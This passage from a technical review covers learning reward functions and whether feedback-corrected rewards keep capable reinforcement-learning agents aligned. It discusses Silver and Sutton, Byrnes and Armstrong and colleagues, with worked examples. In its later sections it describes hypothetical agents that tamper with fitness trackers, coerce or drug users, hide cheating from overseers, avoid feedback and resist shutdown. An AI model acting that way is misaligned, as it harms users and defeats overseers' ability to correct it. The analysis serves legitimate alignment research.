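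BC-IRL avoids this extra computation by keeping a single policy throughout. A compromise would be to train several policies, each at a different stage of training, and average their meta-gradients. One update to a policy that has just started training gives little information about the reward, so this approach might need several updates per round. It has not been tested in any of the experiments on BC-IRL.

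The reward-repair study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offers some support for valuing variety over skill. Their results hardly changed when they replaced their reference policies with randomly initialised ones. They conclude that a reference policy matters for the states and actions it covers, not for how well it performs.

If the designer knows the environment where the reward will be used, the learning method can account for it from the start. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two approaches. The usual one learns a reward in the original environment and then plans with it in the new one, so errors from the first stage carry over. Their alternative solves the value equations of both environments together, which removes the first-order effect of errors in the original environment's equations. Halving a small error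 therefore cuts its effect to roughly a quarter. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. The joint method assumes that the expert's behaviour reflects the right goal, so it doesn't help if the expert and the designer want different things.

### Stopping early

Early stopping addresses only over-optimisation. A reward that compensates for one learner can mislead another from the first update, and a new policy can meet a falsely rewarded state at any time. The geometric stopping rule also needs an upper bound on the angle between the learned and true rewards. A designer with only 100 recordings has no obvious way to find this bound. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, where those are available.

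The advice to train for no longer than the repair did is easier to follow, but the number of steps is an imperfect measure of optimisation. A more efficient algorithm could optimise the reward just as much in a tenth of the steps. It would be safer to check the policy's behaviour at intervals and stop when it gets worse, if the designer can tell when that happens.

### Restricting the learned part to shaping

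A designer who has a reward could let the method learn only a potential-based shaping term, which cannot change which policy is optimal even if the term is learned with errors. This restriction would also prevent the method from improving the designer's reward, and it does not help with the arm, where there is no reward to shape.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applies the idea to language models. The method, MeRLa, adds a learned term $\Phi$ to an existing reward model's score for each response. It trains $\Phi$ on preferences from many tasks, not through a policy update, and freezes it before reinforcement learning begins. A penalty keeps $\Phi$ close to the form

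$$\Phi(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\left[\gamma\,\varphi(x,y_{\le t}) - \varphi(x,y_{<t})\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\varphi$ is a potential for each partial response.

Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when the penalty is zero. At $\gamma = 1$, the sum reduces to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. The more serious problem is that Chu's proof sketch treats this difference as independent of the policy, although the policy chooses the finished response. For example, suppose two responses have base scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and final potentials of 0 and 0.5, and the prompt's potential is 0. With MeRLa's weight of 0.3 on $\Phi$, the scores become 1.0 and 1.05, so the response with the lower base score now scores higher.

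Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee at $\gamma = 1$. But $\Phi$ would then add the same amount to the total reward of every response to a prompt, and GRPO, which compares each response with the average of its group, would cancel it. MeRLa improved GRPO's results with an eight-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 90.8% on a test of following instructions and from 44.5% to 53.4% on mathematics problems. Those gains must come from changing how responses score relative to one another, which the restriction should have prevented, so they are evidence that the learned reward is better but not that the method of learning it is safe.

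True shaping may also help less than expected. It doesn't change the exact policy update, and Gupta and colleagues prove that it can make the estimated update noisier.

### Keeping the designer's reward in the outer objective

Gupta and colleagues instead let the learned reward take any form and judge the resulting policy by its return under the designer's reward alone. Their method, BARFI, combines that reward with hints from the designer, such as a bonus for actions that seem sensible, and learns how to weight each one in each state. If a hint makes the policy worse by the designer's reward, the outer gradient reduces the hint's weight. BARFI also avoids the one-step shortcut by using the full hypergradient, with a series to approximate the inverse Hessian.

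The experiments tested good and bad hints on two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps. In MountainCar, it must drive an underpowered car out of a valley, and the best possible score is about 1.

| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
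| Hint added to the reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did slightly worse than simply adding a good hint, but it was the only method that did well in every column. Gupta and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping did not apply here, because these hints depended on the agent's action as well as the state. The last row is therefore not evidence against potential-based shaping in general.

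In a grid where the designer's reward was 100 for reaching the goal, a misleading hint added a bonus of 50 for entering the centre. An agent trained on the sum of the two could keep re-entering the centre to collect the bonus. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre. An imitation loss could correct the reward similarly only if this looping changed the policy's actions in recorded states.

The outer objective checks how one learner behaves in one environment, so it protects the policy more than the reward. The learned reward can still compensate for that learner's limitations, which Gupta and colleagues count as an advantage. BARFI also learns the discount factor and penalises large discount factors, which favours rewards that immediately distinguish the best action. Such a reward can resemble an action value, and a new learner with a larger discount factor could get stuck in the same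 kind of loop as Dabney and Barto's agent. Anyone who reuses the reward should therefore keep the learned discount factor with it and also check the new policy against the designer's reward.

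## Whether a reward corrected by feedback can keep a capable agent aligned

Many of the failures in the last section appear after someone freezes the reward and trains a new policy on it. A designer could instead keep correcting the reward for as long as the agent is in use. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose this for agents that learn mostly by trial and error and could become far more capable than people. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Fortune, 2026). The dispute is over whether such corrections would keep the agent *aligned*, meaning that it keeps pursuing what its users want even when it can plan better than they can.

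### A reward that users adjust

Silver and Sutton object to training in which an expert judges an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it, because the agent can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They would rather reward measurable consequences, which they call grounded signals. For example, a health assistant's reward could depend on the user's heart rate, and the reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who has eaten the cake.

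No single signal covers everything a user wants, so a neural network combines several. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback is used to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as a two-level optimisation, with user feedback at the top and the measured signals below. It is the two-level problem from earlier, with user feedback in place of the imitation loss.

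The proposal doesn't include an algorithm, and it leaves open how feedback would change the network and how many policy updates would come between changes. A footnote suggests treating feedback as the agent's overall objective and the learned reward as an intrinsic reward that helps maximise it. This is close to the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues. The LIRPG algorithm would then be a natural candidate, with feedback replacing the game score.

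Unlike recordings, feedback can favour behaviour that is better than any expert's, and it covers the states that the agent reaches. If the robot arm folds against its base, someone can object, whereas an imitation loss is never evaluated at that position. However, judging an updated policy with feedback generally requires trying it on real users, while the imitation loss needs only the recordings.

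Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit in correcting the reward through feedback. If an agent that makes paperclips starts to alarm people, their concern could change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, but concede there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Whether any combination of signals is safe

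Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of actor-critic agents, agrees that reinforcement learning could produce very powerful AI. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that this plan would produce an agent that cooperates only while doing so serves its own goals.

His first premise is that an agent can raise any measured signal in ways the user would hate. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's activity tracker to a paint shaker. It could raise hours of sleep by drugging the user, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. Feedback is also a signal, so the agent could coerce the user into giving a good rating.

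Byrnes interprets the upper level as a small learning algorithm that sets the weights on, say, 100 signals, guided by "good" and "bad" buttons, though he admits he may have misread the proposal. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting of the weights gives a powerful agent a dangerous goal, a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help.

The conclusion follows if the premise holds for every reward that the network could represent. Byrnes's examples make this plausible for weighted sums of sensor readings. But Silver and Sutton's network could also use the agent's other observations, and might learn to give a low score when the tracker is on a machine. Byrnes replies that learning inside the reward function changes how an agent can exploit it but doesn't prevent exploitation. He offers to say how an agent could exploit the result if anyone specifies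 the training data and the loss. That is a fair challenge to a proposal without an algorithm, but it isn't a proof. The error-regret theorem doesn't settle the question either, since it shows only that a misleading reward with a small error can exist.

One commenter objected that human feedback would fix these examples, because an agent early in training is too weak to coerce anyone without receiving bad ratings, so it should learn that coercion is bad. Byrnes replies that a chess program can learn early on that losing its queen is bad and still discover a winning queen sacrifice later, because a capable learner keeps searching and isn't limited to what it learned early.

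The analogy is imperfect because a chess program can try millions of sacrifices in simulation. An agent that has never successfully coerced a user has to predict the result, and its prediction depends on what it has learned to value. Byrnes says elsewhere in the discussion that such agents tend to value whatever has regularly come just before reward. In ordinary use, that could be the user's life improving, the user feeling satisfied, or the user pressing "good". An agent could learn to value any of these and receive the same ratings, but only valuing the first would rule out manipulating the user.

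More feedback can separate them only in situations that have arisen and where they visibly differ, such as when a user presses "good" and later regrets it. This limit is also why Michaud and colleagues' network could mistake a missing goal block for success. So the commenter is right about failures that people have seen and can recognise, but this doesn't show that feedback would teach an agent to avoid coercion once coercion works.

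### When the reward changes but the forecasts don't

Even a good reward doesn't directly control what an actor-critic agent plans to do. Byrnes points out that the agent evaluates a new plan with its critic, whose forecasts come from past experience. In his human example, many people refuse to try an addictive drug, though it would feel rewarding, because they expect a bad result. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which changes the reward to fit their forecast. People may applaud this choice, but a designer would worry about an agent that edited its own reward in the same way.

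A correction from users therefore takes time to change the agent's plans. Suppose the critic's forecast for a plan is 10, and users then change the plan's reward to −10. If each experience of the plan moves the forecast a tenth of the way to the new value, the forecast falls to 8 after the first experience and becomes negative only after the seventh. The program could avoid some of this repetition by rescoring stored experience with the new reward, but it has no stored experience of a plan that the agent has never tried.

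The commenter who had suggested that human feedback would fix Byrnes's examples also thought that Byrnes had focused too much on flawed rewards, and that bad generalisation was the more realistic danger. Byrnes answered that continued learning usually corrects bad generalisation, because the agent tries the plan, receives the actual reward and updates its critic. This correction can fail if the agent does something irreversible, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its reward function, or if it deliberately avoids the experiences that would correct it. The commenter replied that rewards may not cover the abstract conclusions that a very intelligent agent reaches, and that people may be unable to judge its work. Byrnes agreed that no reward function for judging behaviour could be relied on all the way to superintelligence.

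The disagreement is therefore narrower than the original exchange suggests. Feedback can correct mistakes if people recognise them and the agent's actions are reversible. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example meets both conditions, since people notice the paperclips early and the agent accepts the new reward.

### Planning around the correction

Developers already correct agents by training them, watching what they do, and changing the reward or the environment if something goes wrong. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and expects it to work for a long time. He argues that it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle to plan around. An agent that expects a correction can hide the behaviour that would provoke it.

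Suppose a fitness assistant earns reward for recorded steps. If it leaves the tracker on a paint shaker all day, it earns 100 points, but the user notices and changes the reward, so the agent can expect no more points by the old standard. If it shakes the tracker only at night, it earns 30 points a day and the user never notices. With a daily discount factor $\gamma$, hiding is worth $30/(1-\gamma)$ points. At $\gamma = 0.5$ this is 60 points, so the agent cheats openly and the user can correct it. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 300 points, so the more far-sighted agent hides its cheating and the user never discovers the same flaw in the reward.

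This incentive requires an agent whose estimated returns extend past a change in the reward. BC-IRL's policy update has no such returns, because it scores each batch with the current reward and has no term for the effect of the arm's actions on later values of $\psi$. Silver and Sutton's agents, by contrast, would pursue goals over months or years while users kept adjusting the reward. An agent that could predict those adjustments might well have a reason to prevent them. Byrnes accepts that shortening the agent's horizon to an hour or so might help, but this would also give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

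His argument also assumes that nothing else in training makes the agent care about people. He attributes most human kindness to innate social drives, and the apparent kindness of language models to their training on human text. An agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning would have neither. How far this applies depends on how the agent starts out and how much of its early behaviour survives. Silver and Sutton's example of learning from experience, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people and generated 100 million more. Human examples were therefore about 0.1% of the proofs, although that share doesn't measure their influence.

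### Would exploitation hold back capability too?

In the longest exchange under Byrnes's post, a commenter was more hopeful, arguing that reinforcement learning produced superhuman players of games like chess partly because the rewards in those games are almost impossible to exploit. In research and programming, by contrast, an agent might learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, or code that passes tests but doesn't work. Developers would then have to solve reward exploitation before they could build extremely capable agents, and the solution might also help with alignment.

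Byrnes replied that developers could get around the problem by giving people a reward button and telling them to press it only when they are sure the result is good. An agent asked to earn a billion dollars, for instance, would get its reward after the money had arrived and the owner had checked for problems. This makes rewards rare, but he expects any route to human-level AI to produce agents that can learn from them. The method would work until the agent could seize the button.

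The commenter objected that keeping people involved would sacrifice most of the value of automation. Byrnes pointed out that the agent would still do all the work, and the owner would judge only the result. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. But he thinks the method would fail for alignment research, because experts disagree about which arguments are correct and an agent could earn its reward with a persuasive mistake. The commenter was more optimistic that checking research is much easier than producing it.

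Byrnes has the stronger argument on commercial tasks. A buyer's check removes the failures that the buyer can detect, which are the ones that make a product hard to sell. It doesn't remove harmful methods that leave the result intact, or harms that appear after the check, so capability could keep growing while those problems remain. But his answer assumes that rare rewards will be enough to train such agents, which is a prediction about algorithms that he says nobody has invented yet.

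Someone else suggested that Silver might say developers will have time to improve their methods before agents become dangerous. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the technical problem can be solved, though he guesses it can. He also worries that developers would train away the visible warning signs and believe they had solved the problem. According to another comment, the crux is how capable AI is when the corrections stop working. If the corrections fail early, developers will notice and have to invest in alignment. If they fail only after AI can do alignment research, AI may help. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet solve alignment.

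### Learning that the agent can influence

The argument so far treats exploiting a reward and changing it as similar dangers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) treat changing the reward as a separate problem by asking whether the agent's actions affect which reward it learns.

Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $\mu$ be one of the environments it might be in. A learning process gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it has the form

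$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The right reward then depends only on facts about the environment. The history is evidence about those facts, so the agent can use it to learn which reward is right but can't change that.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't push the learned reward in a chosen direction on average. Formally, the expected reward function, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R\right]$, must be the same for every policy $\pi$, whatever has happened so far. This condition is weaker than being uninfluenceable, and an agent can still influence some unriggable processes.

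Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer. In their grid-world version, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the banker's money if its learned goal is "banker", and 1 for reaching the doctor's stethoscope if its learned goal is "doctor". Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is closer than the mother, and an agent that asks neither parent gives each goal a probability of one half. The table compares the agent that adopts the first answer with one whose goal is defined as what the mother would say.

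| What the agent knows about the answers | Kind of learning | What the agent does | Score by its own learned goal | Score by the mother's answer | Best score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
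| All four combinations are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, but on an unknown answer | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most relevant to user feedback. The agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but it avoids asking because the answer would replace a goal that is easy to satisfy. A fitness assistant might similarly avoid asking how the user feels.

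In the third row, asking the father doesn't favour either career on average, but it gives the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree, so unriggability isn't enough. Unriggability is also easily lost in this case. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong considers an agent that finds one parent's diary. The disagreements are then usually no longer equally likely in both directions, so the agent can rig the result by choosing whom to ask.

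### Recordings and live approval

Armstrong and colleagues compare an agent told to maximise a reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago with one told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. Only the second agent can change its instruction, by writing the contents itself. Recorded demonstrations are like the first case, because nothing the arm does can alter the 100 reaches. Live approval is like the second, because the agent's behaviour affects what users say and whether they say anything.

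Although its recordings are fixed, BC-IRL is not strictly uninfluenceable, because its reward gradient also depends on the actions the arm tries and the states it visits. Two runs with the same recordings can therefore learn different rewards. The arm has no incentive to exploit this, since its policy update treats the reward as fixed. Computing the reward from the recordings and a known model of the arm, without the arm's own experience, would remove the influence.

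An agent can also have a dangerous incentive when the learning process is uninfluenceable, because uninfluenceability protects only the choice of reward and not the measurements that the reward uses. Suppose the designer permanently defines the reward as the user's satisfaction rating. The agent can't change that definition, but it can still gain by forcing the user to give high ratings. The proposal looks like this example if feedback is the agent's single overall objective, as Silver and Sutton's footnote suggests.

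To fix this, Armstrong and colleagues base the reward on what the feedback would have been if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent then gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its message isn't evidence of what someone would have written under the default policy. This remedy is harder to apply to Silver and Sutton's proposal, because a user can't report the effects of a fitness plan that the agent never carried out.

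They also conclude that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a serious problem for correction by feedback, because the agent can influence the reward through the same process people use to fix it. Recordings avoid this problem, but they can't correct a mistake that nobody foresaw when making them.

### Harm that one update can't detect

A one-step gradient makes the timing of corrections more important because it measures only how a change in the reward affects the next policy update. It can therefore support a reward that later causes harm. For example, a fitness assistant can do nothing, encourage the user to walk, or tamper with the tracker, and its reward is $\psi$ per thousand recorded steps.

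| Action | Initial probability | Recorded steps (thousands) | User's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage walking | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| Tamper with the tracker | 0.001 | 10 | −10 |

Let the policy have one softmax parameter per action, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\psi = 0$ at the start. The one-step derivative of average satisfaction with respect to $\psi$ is

$$\sum_a p_a^2\,(S_a-\bar S)(F_a-\bar F) \approx +0.125,$$

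where $p_a$ is the probability of an action, $S_a$ its recorded steps and $F_a$ the user's satisfaction, and the bars denote averages under the policy. The positive sign means that the outer loop should reward recorded steps. For the next update this is correct, because the main effect is more encouragement. But if the policy trains to completion on any fixed positive $\psi$, it always tampers, and average satisfaction falls from 0.489 to −10.

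Tampering barely affects the derivative because its probability, $p_a$, enters squared. One factor of $p_a$ comes from how strongly the policy update changes that probability, and the other from how much the change affects average satisfaction. When $p_a$ is 0.001, tampering changes the derivative by less than 0.1%, even though it is by far the worst action.

If users keep giving honest feedback, the outer loop can still correct the reward later. When policy steps are small and the agent still does nothing half the time, the derivative becomes negative once tampering reaches about 3% of actions. That may be soon enough for a misplaced tracker, but it is too late for an action that can't be undone.

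The correction disappears if tampering also changes the feedback. If the agent can make the satisfaction reading show 10 when it tampers, recorded steps and recorded satisfaction are equal for every action, and the derivative becomes $\sum_a p_a^2(S_a-\bar S)^2$, which is never negative. The outer loop therefore never lowers $\psi$, however common tampering becomes. Recordings of a human coach who always encourages walking would still provide a check, because the imitation loss rises as tampering replaces encouragement, whatever the satisfaction reading shows. This check would work only in situations the recordings cover.

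Differentiating through more updates would give tampering more weight, since its probability grows during training. But with live feedback, users have to experience the harm from the later policy before the gradient can include it, unless a simulator can predict their reactions.
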